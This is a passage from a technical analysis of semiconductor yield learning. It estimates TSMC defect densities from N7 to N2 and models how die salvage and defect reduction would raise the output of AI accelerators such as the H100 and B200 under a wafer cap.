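D(N) = D(1) × N^(−b)

N is the cumulative number of wafers, and each doubling of N lowers the defect density by the same percentage. If the exponent b is 0.32, the reduction is 20%. A factory that starts the same number of wafers every month doubles its total between months 1 and 2, but the next doublings take two months, then four, then eight. A power law therefore predicts much slower late progress than an exponential does. It also ties learning to the number of wafers processed, so it predicts slower learning if a cap reduces that number.

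An exponential and a power law may fit a short record equally well. Suppose a factory with constant wafer starts has a defect density of 0.20 after 6 months and 0.10 after 24. An exponential through those two points falls to 0.05 after 42 months, while a power law falls only to 0.076. Under Murphy's model, the reference die would then yield 67.5% on the exponential forecast and 56% on the power-law forecast.

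Total yield often follows an S-shape, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *Yield learning curve models in semiconductor manufacturing* (Tirkel, 2013) gets this shape by giving every production step its own exponential curve and multiplying the step yields together. Suppose ten steps each lose 40% of dies at first, and each loss halves every six months. Total yield starts at 0.6% and rises to 11%, 35%, 60%, 78% and 88% at six-month intervals. Early on, fixing one step does little because the other nine still lose most of the dies. *Compound Learning Curve Model for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ha, 2010) combines an ordinary learning curve with a growth curve.

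Large dies show more of the S-shaped yield curve than small ones. If defect density falls exponentially, Poisson yield rises fastest, in percentage points per month, when dies average one killing defect each. The reference die reaches this point at 0.12 defects per cm², when its yield is 37%. A 100 mm² phone chip would reach it at 1 defect per cm², probably long before the chip went on sale.

### Volume, variety and engineering

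Accounts differ on whether this learning comes automatically as a factory runs more wafers or from deliberate work. If it comes from deliberate work, two factories with the same output can learn at very different speeds.

Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that the learning curve results from deliberate work to improve yield and is not an incidental result of production volume. An earlier account of their statistics, by Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, makes a weaker claim. It found that volume was not the only thing that set the pace of learning, and that companies could speed it up by assigning more engineers to experiments and problem-solving. The extra engineers mattered most for parametric errors, where a step drifts outside its physical tolerances.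 These errors were a more serious problem in new processes.

Chipmakers tend to stress volume. A TSMC slide from April 2025, described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, names production volume and product diversity as the main drivers of faster defect reduction. TSMC said its N2 process had attracted more new designs than earlier nodes had at the same stage. Samsung's foundry head, Han Jin-man, similarly told shareholders that more experience with orders could help raise yields, according to Digitimes. Both companies make chips for outside customers, so they have an obvious interest in this explanation. TSMC also credits engineering for its yield improvements, citing automated fault detection, diagnosis and process control on its *Engineering Performance Optimization* page.

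The two explanations are compatible because engineers need wafers to learn from. On a wafer of 63 reference dies with a 50% yield, chance alone moves the yield by about six percentage points either way. To be reasonably sure that one machine yields three points less than another, engineers need about 35 wafers from each. To detect a one-point difference, they need more than 300 from each, and other differences between wafers would raise these numbers. Volume therefore becomes more useful as the remaining causes get smaller, but engineers still have to compare the machines and fix the worse one.

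A variety of designs could help because each new one contains different layout patterns, some of which expose weaknesses in the process. There is little direct evidence for this. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) analysed ten years of records from a factory that made hardware components, though not wafers. Productivity rose when the factory made several generations of its main product together, and fell when it had to make many versions customised for individual buyers. Experience with the main product didn't carry over noticeably to unrelated products. If chip factories are similar, they would learn more from making a family of related accelerators than from making a random mix of chips.

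The newest econometric estimates measure how far experience spreads between products and countries. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used more than 17,000 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019. Their learning rate, the fall in cost when experience doubles, is 4.5% when experience includes only a supplier's past output of the same technology. It rises to 12.4% when they include the supplier's other technologies, and to 22.3% when they also include production of the same technology in other countries. In that last estimate, a wafer made abroad counts about a seventh as much as one of the supplier's own. The 22.3% applies only when the combined, weighted total doubles, so a supplier that doubles only its own output gains less.

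Goldberg and colleagues provide good evidence that experience spreads, but these rates don't show how fast defect density falls, so they can't go straight into a yield forecast. They infer costs from wafer prices, and wafers can get cheaper without yielding more good dies. The prices may also miss yield gains. One contract they cite required TSMC to deliver a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. When yield rises above such a minimum, the buyer gets more good dies for the same price per wafer. Their data also identify suppliers only by country, and what looks like learning from abroad could partly be better equipment that everyone buys.

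Hatch and Mowery found that part of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, so a company effectively loses that knowledge when it moves the process to another factory. The loss was smaller when the two factories were close together and had identical equipment. Factories that began with very high defect densities found it hard to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes.

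Companies still have reasons to start before a process is ready. Appleyard and colleagues simulated the costs of eight processes for making the same kind of memory chip. A die cost about $15 before yield losses, and one early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per good chip than the producer with the best yields. But entering the market late generally cost more in lost revenue than starting with poor yields. Chipmakers under this pressure will leave more of the learning until after production begins, which is also when wafers would start to count against a quota.

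Hatch and Mowery found that each new process disrupts learning on existing ones because engineers leave them to debug the new one. The yield of an accelerator that stays in production while its factory introduces newer processes may therefore improve more slowly than its early record suggests.

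## Finding where an accelerator starts on the defect curve

To forecast how much an accelerator's yield will improve, we need a starting defect density. TSMC measures defect density all the time but rarely publishes it. For the four nodes from N7 to N2, the public record is little more than one number, a few readings from charts and a series of comparisons between nodes. To use this record, we also need to know how old the node was when each accelerator arrived.

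A node's age here means the time since mass production began, which was Q2 2018 for N7, Q2 2020 for N5, Q4 2022 for N3 and Q4 2025 for N2. These dates could be off by a quarter or so, because a foundry decides for itself what counts as mass production.

### Defect densities on N7 and N5

The firmest figure comes from TSMC, which disclosed that N7 had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after mass production began (Cutress, 2020, *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*). At that density, about half of the dies on the reference wafer would be free of defects under Murphy's model.

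Cutress also covered the symposium in August 2020 where TSMC presented N5, which had entered mass production the quarter before. From a linear-scale graph TSMC showed there, Cutress put N5 at 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm². TSMC expected that figure to fall below 0.10 in the next quarter, and said N5 had fewer defects than N7 had at the same age. Cutress suggested that extreme ultraviolet lithography helped, because one exposure with it can replace about four steps with the older light source, and each step can add defects.

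The other N5 reading comes from Tom's Hardware's estimate of the cost of the RTX 5090's die. It used a TSMC graph to put the defect density at about 0.05 to 0.06 six quarters after mass production began. The article labels the curve "N5/N6", which must be a slip for N5/N4, since N6 is a variant of N7. Tom's Hardware assumed a density of 0.05 at the time of writing, four and a half years into N5's life, but said the real figure might be lower.

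N5's defect density roughly halved in the 15 months between the two chart readings. Allowing for the uncertainty in both readings, it fell by 3–5% a month. At the midpoint of that range, the density would have been about 0.08 after three quarters, slightly better than N7's 0.09, which agrees with TSMC's comparison of the two nodes. This supports the estimate somewhat, but two people's readings of two different charts are a weak basis for a learning rate.

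There are no readings after six quarters. If N5 had kept improving at the same rate, it would have reached about 0.012 defects per cm² after four and a half years, about a quarter of the 0.05 that Tom's Hardware assumed. Learning usually slows, so the true figure is probably between the two. For the reference die, Murphy's model gives a yield of 91% at the lower density and 67.5% at the higher one.

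### Comparisons without numbers on N3 and N2

In April 2023, TSMC said N3's defect density was already on par with N5's at the same stage, according to *TSMC 2023 North America Technology Symposium Overview Part 5* (Nenni, 2023). N3 was then one or two quarters into mass production. Taken literally, the comparison puts N3 at about 0.10 defects per cm², but this is an inference from someone's reading of an N5 chart, and TSMC may not define a "stage" by the calendar.

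A later variant can also have its own problems. ComputerBase, a German hardware site, reported yield problems with N3P, which TSMC started producing in 2024.

N2 is harder to place because reports of the same TSMC slide contradict each other. TSMC showed the slide in April 2025, two quarters before mass production. Tom's Hardware first says that N2 had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage. Further down, it says that N2's curve starts higher than N5's, then drops steeply and ends close to N3's. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* says that N2's defect density matched N5's and was lower than N3's and N7's.

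The chart can't settle the matter. The version in the Tom's Hardware article is credited "Data by TSMC, re-drawn by DALL-E/Chat-GPT", and an image generator can't be relied on to keep a curve at the right height, so measurements taken from that picture would be unreliable. All three accounts are compatible with a weaker claim, that N2 was roughly in line with earlier nodes shortly before mass production. Even that would be a good result, because N2 is TSMC's first node with transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides.

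In 2026, with N2 in production, TSMC described the node's yield favourably but gave no figures. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) reports that Hou, a senior vice president, described an improved yield learning curve despite the node's greater complexity. In a press release the same month, TSMC (2026) mentioned the "strong yield performance" of its 2 nm platform. In October, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that N2 had a good yield, according to the Chinese transcript published by 张 in *台积电法说会*.

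TSMC's accounts show that N2 is still a young node. It brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 8% in the third. Gross margin fell in the third quarter as N2 shipments rose, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). A new node can lower margins even when its yield is excellent, because its early output has to bear the heavy depreciation of new factories, so the fall in margin does not by itself imply poor yields.

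The number of designs is a better sign, if TSMC is right that variety speeds up learning. *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 customers had sent TSMC four times as many finished N2 designs as they had for N3 at the same stage. We can't calculate the defect density from that number, but if N2 has followed N5's defect curve, it had about 0.08 defects per cm² in the third quarter of 2026 and will be near 0.055 in the second quarter of 2027.

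| Node | Age | Defects per cm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 3 quarters | 0.09 | Disclosed by TSMC |
| N5 | 1 quarter | 0.10–0.11 | Read off a chart |
| N5 | 6 quarters | 0.05–0.06 | Read off a chart |
| N5 | 4.5 years | 0.05 | Assumed |
| N3 | 1–2 quarters | On par with N5 | Disclosed, no number |
| N2 | 2 quarters before mass production | In line with earlier nodes | Disclosed on a chart, accounts differ |
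| N2 | 3 quarters | 0.08 | Assumed, from N5's readings |

### Why TSMC's figure may not fit a large die

A process that the industry considers healthy may still be useless for accelerators. Cutress writes that anything below 0.5 defects per cm² is usually good. Under Murphy's model, a density of 0.5 would mean a yield of about 62% for a 100 mm² phone chip, but 6% for the reference die, or about four clean dies per wafer.

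TSMC also gives no yield formula with its figures. If it calculated the 0.09 from yields, using a formula that assumes more clustering than Murphy's, then Murphy's model underestimates N7's yield.

Phone processors were the first products on N5, so readings from its first year probably reflect them more than anything the size of an accelerator. Readings from small dies miss the extra edge losses of large ones, so they can understate an accelerator's losses. They can also overstate them, because a defect density calculated from a small die includes any systematic loss on that die, and some of that loss may not grow with area.

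TSMC says its experience over several generations has improved yield and defect density, even for complex designs. Nenni reports this claim and a sixfold rise from 2022 to 2026 in shipments of dies larger than 500 mm². That growth is evidence that customers find large dies worth buying, but it doesn't show what share of the dies work, because customers this short of chips would presumably also buy wafers with mediocre yields.

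A single defect density for a node also averages over factories. TSMC is bringing up five phases of N2 factories within one year. Each new phase has to stabilize its own machines, so N2's average could improve more slowly than its best factory. TSMC reports that its overseas factories have matched the yields of those in Taiwan, which suggests that it copies processes well, but a customer whose wafers come from a new phase might still see a lower yield than the node's average.

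The press reports yield percentages more often than defect densities, but a percentage means little without the area of the circuit tested. At the July 2026 earnings call, TSMC said that A14, the node planned for 2028, had reached a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory array. Engineers like to test with such arrays because the regular structure lets them locate each failed cell. If the array covers 10 mm², which is plausible at this density, a 90% yield implies a yield of about 1% for the reference die under Murphy's model. If it covered 100 mm², the reference die's yield would be 45%. Memory arrays also often have spare rows and columns to replace faulty ones, so a yield counted after repair would leave out some of the defects.

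AleksandarK, in *TSMC Boosts 2 nm Yields by 6%, Passing Savings to Customers*, relays a rumour, posted on X by someone described as a TSMC employee, that N2 test runs had yielded 6% more than a baseline. The baseline and the kind of test chip are unknown, and the 6% could be relative or in percentage points.

Some yield percentages are for packaging rather than the die. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026), for example, reports a yield of over 98% for CoWoS packaging. An accelerator could have that packaging yield even if half of its dies failed at wafer probe.

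### How old a node is when its accelerators ship

NVIDIA has usually been late to adopt a new process node. It announced the A100 in May 2020 with shipments already under way, and it said H100 systems would start shipping in October 2022. Its first large sales of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, came in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Rubin was due in the second half of 2026 and, according to TweakTown, would use a 3 nm process.

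For N2, a candidate is Microsoft's Maia 300. Chang (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts*, describes Microsoft as an early adopter of the node. The table assumes the chip ships in volume sometime in 2027.

| Accelerator | Node family | Node's mass production began | Chip's volume shipments began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | N7 | Q2 2018 | Q2 2020 | 8 quarters |
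| H100 | N5 | Q2 2020 | Q4 2022 | 10 quarters |
| B200 | N5 | Q2 2020 | Q4 2024 | 18 quarters |
| Rubin | N3 | Q4 2022 | Second half of 2026 (scheduled) | 15–16 quarters |
| Maia 300 | N2 | Q4 2025 | 2027 (assumed) | 5–8 quarters |

The shipping dates are approximate, since a company can announce shipments well before it delivers large numbers. Moving any date by a quarter or two would not change the pattern. All four NVIDIA chips arrived at least two years after their node.

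Yield is one likely reason for the delay. At N5's defect density in August 2020, Murphy's model gives a yield of 90% for a 100 mm² phone chip and 45% for the reference die. Phone makers could start immediately, but a company that needed reticle-sized dies had good reason to wait while other customers' production helped bring defects down. Yield can't be the whole explanation, because design schedules also matter and NVIDIA stayed on the N5 family for the B200 long after N3 was available.

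The gaps depend on whether we count from the start of the original node or of the variant the chip uses. The H100 and B200 use variants of N5 that TSMC customised for NVIDIA. The B200's is called 4NP, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a version of N4P. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says that N4P was in its third year of volume production, so production started in 2023. The B200 came one or two years after that, instead of four and a half years after N5. Rubin reportedly uses N3P, which was about two years old when Rubin was due.

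For N5, it seems more appropriate to measure a process's age from the start of its family. N4 and N4P are enhancements of N5, so they inherit most of its steps and most of what engineers have learned about them, and TSMC's chart puts N5 and N4 on a single curve. The chart also puts N3 and N3P on a single curve, but given the reported trouble with N3P, using the family's age may make Rubin's process look more mature than it was.

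### How much improvement is left after launch

Yield learning raises the number of good dies per wafer for years, but it starts with the process node, not the accelerator, and the steepest part is over by the time a typical accelerator ships.

Judging by shipping dates makes the process look slightly more mature than it was. Fabrication and packaging take time, so the first accelerators to ship come from wafers started perhaps two quarters earlier. That puts the H100's first wafers about eight quarters into N5's life and the A100's about six quarters into N7's.

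TSMC's chart of defect densities stops six quarters after mass production began. Of the NVIDIA chips in the table, only the A100 had wafers in production by then, and they had only just started. No public figures cover any part of the other three chips' commercial lives, so any estimate of how much their yields rose after launch has to be extrapolated from the earlier curve.

Suppose the reference die enters production eight quarters into N5's life, as the H100 did. If the defect density keeps falling at its early rate of about 4% a month, a wafer has 45 clean dies at first and 56 two years later, a rise of 24%. If the density instead stops falling at 0.05 per cm², the value that Tom's Hardware assumed, the wafer has about 43 clean dies throughout. By comparison, the readings from N5's first six quarters imply a rise from 28 clean dies to 41, or about 44%.

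So good dies per wafer may well rise for years after a launch like the H100's, but slowly, and from a level that leaves limited room for improvement. Neither extension produces a large gain, because either learning continued strongly and the node had so few defects at launch that few dies were left to save, or many dies were still failing at launch because learning had stalled. A large gain would require defect density to stay high until launch and then drop, which could happen if the new product's own volume and engineering attention restarted the learning. N5's public record doesn't rule that out.

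The B200 had even less yield improvement ahead of it. If defect density kept falling, its first wafers, at about 16 quarters, would already have had 56 clean dies, and two more years could add only four. The A100 is harder to judge, because the only N7 figure is from the third quarter. Tom's Hardware describes N7's improvement as more gradual than N5's, so the A100 may have started further from the end of its curve than the H100 did.

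An accelerator that arrives early on N2 would gain more from yield learning than one that arrives later. If the Maia 300 ships in early 2027, its first wafers started about nine months into the node's life. If N2 follows N5, each wafer would then yield about 34 clean copies of a reference-sized die. Two years later it would yield 50 if the defect density kept falling, or 43 if it stopped at 0.05, a gain of between 26% and 48%. Shipping at the end of 2027 would put the first wafers at about 18 months and cut the gain to between 4% and 32%. That nine-month delay would remove much of the gain, and almost all of it if the density stopped falling at 0.05. The gain under a wafer cap likewise depends on how old the node is when the cap begins, so an N2 design that is early on its curve in 2027 will no longer be early if the cap begins in 2029.

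These figures cover only the node's general defect density. Engineers also fix faults in a new accelerator's own layout in the months after the first wafers, whatever the node's age. A new chip's yield can therefore improve quickly at first even on an old node, and someone watching only that chip could mistake these one-time fixes for a trend that will last for years. Telling the two apart would require yields from other large dies on the same node. If those stayed flat while the new chip's yield improved, the gain came from fixes to its layout.

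## Allowing for dies sold with faulty blocks switched off

The count so far includes only defect-free dies. Salvage adds dies with a few broken processor blocks that the product can do without. It adds the most dies when defects are common, so it raises yield more at the start of a cap than later, which makes the loosening factor smaller.

### What NVIDIA switches off

The processor blocks on GH100, the H100's die, are wired in pairs, with nine pairs to a group and eight groups on the die. The main H100 uses 66 of the 72 pairs. NVIDIA also leaves part of the cache and memory system unused:

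| Part | Full GH100 die | Main H100 | H100 on an expansion card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor blocks | 144 | 132 | 114 |
| Groups of blocks | 8 | 8 | 7 or 8 |
| Shared (L2) cache | 60 MB | 50 MB | 50 MB |
| Memory controllers | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| HBM stacks | 6 | 5 | 5 |

In floorsweeping, the maker disables the faulty parts of a die and then, if necessary, working parts too, until the die matches the product's specification (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, 2026). Even a perfect GH100 sold as a main H100 therefore has 12 blocks switched off. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) attributes at least some of the gap between the die and the product to spares for defects.

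The location of the faults also matters. Kuruppu and colleagues discuss an NVIDIA patent that describes a fixed profile for each product, which sets how many pairs of blocks software sees in each group. On the H100 they measured, the profile had two groups of nine pairs, five of eight, one of four, and four pairs standing alone. The small group and the single pairs probably allow NVIDIA to use dies that have lost several pairs in one place. This arrangement loses some performance, because programs that link four or eight blocks together could use only 120 of the 132 at once.

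*Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) maps the disabled blocks on 28 H200s, which use the same die as the H100. On 23 of them, six groups had each lost one pair of blocks and two groups were complete. If six faulty pairs were scattered at random, they would fall in six different groups only about 10% of the time. So NVIDIA probably chose most of the disabled pairs to produce this layout, and most of those pairs probably worked.

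The other five H200s had two, three or four pairs switched off in a single group. If faults were scattered at random at 0.10 defects per cm², only about 2% of dies would have two or more faulty pairs in the same group, compared with about 18% (five out of 28) in this sample. The faults may cluster, a single defect may sometimes disable several pairs, or NVIDIA may also switch off pairs that run too slowly. The sample is small, and it contains only dies that NVIDIA sold, so we can't use it to work out how many were thrown away.

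### Spare blocks almost never run out

If we ignore where the faults are, a die qualifies as a main H100 until it loses seven pairs. Losing that many would take far more defects than the reference die's average of 1.6 at 0.20 defects per cm².

Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Theseus*, a design tool for wafer-sized chips, calculate the yield of a chip with spare cores from the binomial distribution. Applied to GH100, with p as the probability that a pair works, their method gives

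probability that at least 66 pairs work = Σ C(72, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(72 − i), summed from i = 66 to 72

Here C(72, i) is the number of ways to choose which i pairs work. Zhu and colleagues calculate p from Murphy's formula, but all the yield formulas give nearly the same p for an area as small as one pair.

Suppose the pairs cover 70% of the reference die, so each has an area of 7.9 mm². At 0.20 defects per cm², each pair has a 1.6% chance of being faulty, and the average die has 1.1 faulty pairs. About one die in 7,000 has more than six. At 0.10 defects per cm², fewer than one die in 500,000 does. Even at 0.20, fewer than one die in a billion has more than 12 separately faulty blocks.

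Clustering makes dies more likely to run out of spare pairs, but not by enough to matter much. With the heavy clustering that the Seeds formula assumes, about 1% of dies would run out at a defect density of 0.20. Without clustering, the density would have to reach about 0.5, the upper end of what Cutress calls good, before 2% of dies ran out.

### The fatal area and the sellable-yield formula

Spares rarely run out, so most dies lost to defects must have a defect in a part that has no spare. These parts probably include the circuits that distribute work to the blocks, the connection to the host computer, and the wiring that carries power and clock signals across the die. The fatal area share, u, is the fraction of the die's area where a defect makes the die unsalvageable.

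The yield formula follows by splitting the die in two. The fatal part has area u × A, and randomly scattered defects miss it with probability exp(−u × A × D0). The rest of the die has enough working blocks with a probability very close to 1. Under the Poisson formula, defects in the two parts are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

sellable yield ≈ exp(−u × A × D0)

This is the ordinary Poisson formula for a smaller die. If u is 0.3, the 814 mm² reference die has the same yield as a 244 mm² die with no salvage at all. These are the results for three values of u, with the defect-free yield for comparison:

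| Fatal area share | Yield at 0.20 | Yield at 0.10 | Yield at 0.05 | Gain, 0.20 to 0.05 | Gain, 0.10 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 1.28× | 1.08× |
| 0.3 | 61% | 78% | 89% | 1.44× | 1.13× |
| 0.4 | 52% | 72% | 85% | 1.63× | 1.18× |
| 1 (no salvage) | 20% | 44% | 67% | 3.4× | 1.50× |

With u at 0.3, reducing the defect density from 0.10 to 0.05 defects per cm² raises the number of sellable dies on a 63-die wafer from 49 to 56, a gain of 13%. The number of defect-free dies rises by 50%, from 28 to 42. The gain in sellable dies is smaller because most of the dies that became defect-free were already good enough to sell.

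Under the Poisson formula, the gain in sellable dies is the gain in defect-free dies raised to the power u. For example, if u is 0.3 and the number of defect-free dies grows by a factor of 1.50, the number of sellable dies grows by a factor of 1.13.

Salvage also makes the choice of yield formula less important. With u × A as the area, the gain from lowering defect density from 0.10 to 0.05 is 1.13-fold under Poisson and Murphy and 1.11-fold under Seeds. Without salvage, the gain ranged from 1.29-fold to 1.50-fold, depending on the formula.

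If N5's defect density kept falling at its early rate, the number of clean H100 dies per wafer would rise by 24% in the first two years of production, as estimated in the last section. With u at 0.3, the number of sellable dies would rise by only 7%, from about 57 to 61.

### How large is the fatal area?

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because chipmakers don't publish this share. Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and on-chip wiring take up perhaps as much as half of a large processor. Designers can protect much of that area too, for instance by giving a cache spare rows, so the fatal share could be well below half. It could also be larger than this reasoning suggests, because some defects inside a processor block, such as a short in the power wiring, might disable the whole die.

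The share also varies between products that use the same die. The H100 needs only five of the six memory connections. The H200 uses all 60 MB of cache, according to Fan and colleagues, and presumably all six connections. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) puts one connection on the A100's die at about 10.5 mm². Six of that size would cover about 63 mm², or nearly 8% of GH100.

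A defect in one of these connections is fatal to an H200, but an H100 can survive it if NVIDIA can choose which connection to leave unused. Adding 8% of the die to the fatal area would reduce the number of sellable H200 dies by about 3% at 0.05 defects per cm².

Tom's Hardware was more cautious about salvage in its estimate for the RTX 5090, a graphics card that needs 21,760 of the 24,576 arithmetic units on its die. Of the 68 dies on a wafer, 47 were perfect and 21 had defects, and it assumed that 55 would qualify. That rescues fewer than half of the defective dies and corresponds to a fatal share of about 0.56. If that were right for the reference die, the gain from 0.10 to 0.05 would be about 1.26-fold. But Tom's Hardware says that nobody outside TSMC and NVIDIA knows the actual split.

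### Why Epoch AI's yield for the B200 is lower

To estimate the B200's production cost, Epoch AI assumed that 40% to 70% of the dies are good, most likely 60%. The B200 has two dies of about 800 mm² each, made on a version of N5 that was several years old by then. With u at 0.3 and a defect density of 0.05, the sellable-yield formula gives 89% for a die of that size.

If 60% of dies are good when a wafer cap begins, higher die yield alone could eventually raise output by two thirds, compared with at most 13% if 89% are good.

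One possible explanation is a dirtier process or a larger fatal area. This table gives the defect density that would produce each of Epoch AI's yields:

| Die yield | No salvage (u = 1) | u = 0.5 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.149 |
| 60% | 0.064 | 0.128 | 0.213 |
| 40% | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.382 |

At the highest densities some dies would run out of spare blocks, so the defect density needed for a given yield would be slightly lower than calculated. Even so, with u at 0.3, a 60% yield would need about twice the defect density that Cutress read from TSMC's chart for N5's first quarter. It's hard to believe that the defect density was that much higher four years later. At 0.05 defects per cm², a larger fatal area alone couldn't bring the yield down to 60% either, because 67% of the dies would have no defects and would count as good even if NVIDIA salvaged nothing.

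Dies can also fail for reasons the formula leaves out. Some run too slowly or use too much power, and some have faults that repeat from wafer to wafer. If these failures were the whole explanation, they would have to eliminate about a third of the dies that survive the defects, which seems too many for a mature process.

A combination is more plausible. Suppose large dies have 0.07 defects per cm², defects are fatal in half of the die area, and a fifth of the remaining dies fail because of speed, power or repeating faults. The yield is then about 60%.

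Epoch AI's range may also not fully count salvaged dies. Epoch AI based it on yields for other large dies on comparable nodes, not on data from the B200. In the first column of the table, a calculation without salvage gives the same 40–70% for densities between 0.045 and 0.115, and those densities are very close to the range of the public readings for N5. If the comparison yields came from calculations like that, the B200's true yield is higher than Epoch AI assumed.

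A shortage of spare blocks is unlikely to be the reason. The B200 uses 148 of the 160 blocks on its two dies, so each die has three spare pairs on average. Fan and colleagues found some B200s with 74 active blocks on each die and others with splits of 72/76 or 70/78, so a die with fewer working blocks can share a package with one that has more. At 0.10 defects per cm² with u at 0.3, only about 0.3% of dies would have more than three faulty pairs.

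My best guess would put the B200's die yield somewhere between 60% and 89%, but the public evidence doesn't narrow it further.

### Selling a fuller version of the same die

A GH100 sold with all 144 blocks switched on would have 9% more active blocks than the main H100, but the gain per wafer would be smaller because some sellable dies still have faults. With u at 0.3 and 0.05 defects per cm², 42 of the 56 sellable dies are perfect. Selling those with 144 blocks and the others with 132 would raise the number of active blocks per wafer by about 7%. The number of sellable dies also rises by 13% as defect density falls from 0.10 to 0.05, so the combined gain in active blocks per wafer would be about 21%.

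More blocks don't always give proportionally more computing, because they share one power budget. Kuruppu and colleagues found that the H100's 700 W limit slows some programs, so moving less data around the chip let the blocks run faster. They found a stronger effect on Tenstorrent's Wormhole accelerator. In its high-precision mode, going from 32 active cores to 64 forced the clock down to 57% of its normal speed, which cancelled most of the expected gain.

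NVIDIA could sell a version with 140 blocks without waiting for perfect dies, because that version could tolerate two faulty pairs. At 0.10 defects per cm², about 98% of the dies that qualify as a main H100 would also qualify for it, if the location of the faults didn't matter. NVIDIA could apparently have had 6% more blocks per die while losing about one die in 50. It stayed at 132, which suggests that other considerations, such as power or keeping one specification for the product's whole life, mattered more than defects.

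Most large accelerators have some blocks in reserve. The counts here come from Fan and colleagues:

| Accelerator | Blocks made | Blocks active | Gain if all were active |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 84 | 80 | 5% |
| A100 | 128 | 108 | 19% |
| H100 (main) and H200 | 144 | 132 | 9% |
| B200 | 160 | 148 | 8% |
| AMD MI300X | 320 | 304 | 5% |

NVIDIA shows little sign of having drawn on this reserve in recent generations. The A100 had the most to gain, but NVIDIA still listed it with 108 blocks when it announced the H100 two years later. The products listed in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that use the H100's architecture all have either 132 or 114 active blocks.

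Unlike the H100, the H200 uses the whole GH100 cache, but it has the same 132 blocks. Better yields may have made it easier to use the whole cache. A more obvious reason is that the H200 was designed to carry more memory, 141 GB against the H100's 80 GB.

The B300, which followed the B200, is a poor test of yield learning because its design changed. SemiAnalysis' *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* describes instructions for 4-bit arithmetic that Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation, introduced. Even if the B300 also has more active blocks, its extra speed can't be credited to yield learning alone.

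NVIDIA's older Tesla accelerators come closer. The K20X, from 2012, used 14 of the 15 blocks on its die, and the K40 used all 15 a year later, a gain of 7%. The K40 had a revised die, though, so better yield may not have been the only reason for the gain.

### Lower-grade versions for weaker dies

The H100 on an expansion card needs only 57 working pairs, so it can use dies with up to 15 faulty ones. Hardly any dies have between seven and 15 faulty pairs by chance. The card is more useful for dies with a fault in the circuits that serve a whole group of blocks. Such a fault would disqualify a die from the main product but not from the card, which can do without an entire group. Fan and colleagues examined a card that had only seven groups.

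The card can also use slower dies. In NVIDIA's preliminary figures, it has 86% of the main H100's blocks but 80% of its peak speed on AI arithmetic, so each block is about 7% slower. It can't use a die with a fault in the circuits that every block depends on, and it needs as much cache and as many memory connections as the main H100.

If every grade counts as an accelerator, selling a lower grade therefore reduces the share of the die where a defect is fatal. Suppose that share is 30% for the main H100 but only 25% for the lower-grade card. As the defect density falls from 0.10 to 0.05, output of the main H100 can grow by 13%, but total output of both grades grows by 11%, because some of the additional H100s would previously have been sold as cards.

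That shift raises computing power without changing the count. Each die sold in the main product instead of the card has 16% more active blocks. The effect on total computing power is small unless cards make up much of the output. If the cards' share of sales fell from 20% to 5%, the average number of active blocks per accelerator would rise by 2%.

Some dies are sold in different markets depending on their grade. Tom's Hardware notes that NVIDIA can sell perfect copies of the RTX 5090's die for professional graphics or for running AI models in data centres, and use badly damaged ones in cheaper gaming cards. Better yields for such a die could increase the supply of AI chips by shifting dies from gaming to AI products, even if the total number sold stayed the same.

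Sales of a lower grade are not a reliable measure of how many weak dies a factory makes, because the maker can switch off working blocks on good dies when demand for the cheaper product exceeds the supply of weak dies.

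## Adding losses outside the die's own defects

In the output formula, line yield accounts for wafers lost before testing, and packaging yield accounts for good dies that never become accelerators. Sellable yield also has to allow for dies that work but run too slowly or use too much power. Salvage already recovers most defective dies on a mature node, so these other losses may leave more room for improvement than defect density does.

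### Wafers scrapped before test

Feng and Ma calculate the overall yield of an ordinary one-die chip by multiplying its wafer, die, packaging and final-test yields. Their wafer yield is the line yield L in the output formula, and P in that formula includes final test.

A wafer goes through so many steps that even tiny risks add up. If each of 1,000 steps has a 1 in 20,000 chance of ruining the wafer, the factory loses about 5% of its wafers. Lowering the risk to 1 in 100,000 per step cuts the loss to 1% and raises output by about 4%. The gain would be much larger only if the factory was scrapping wafers at a very high rate when the cap began. That is unlikely for most accelerators, which arrive after the factory has run the node for two years or more.

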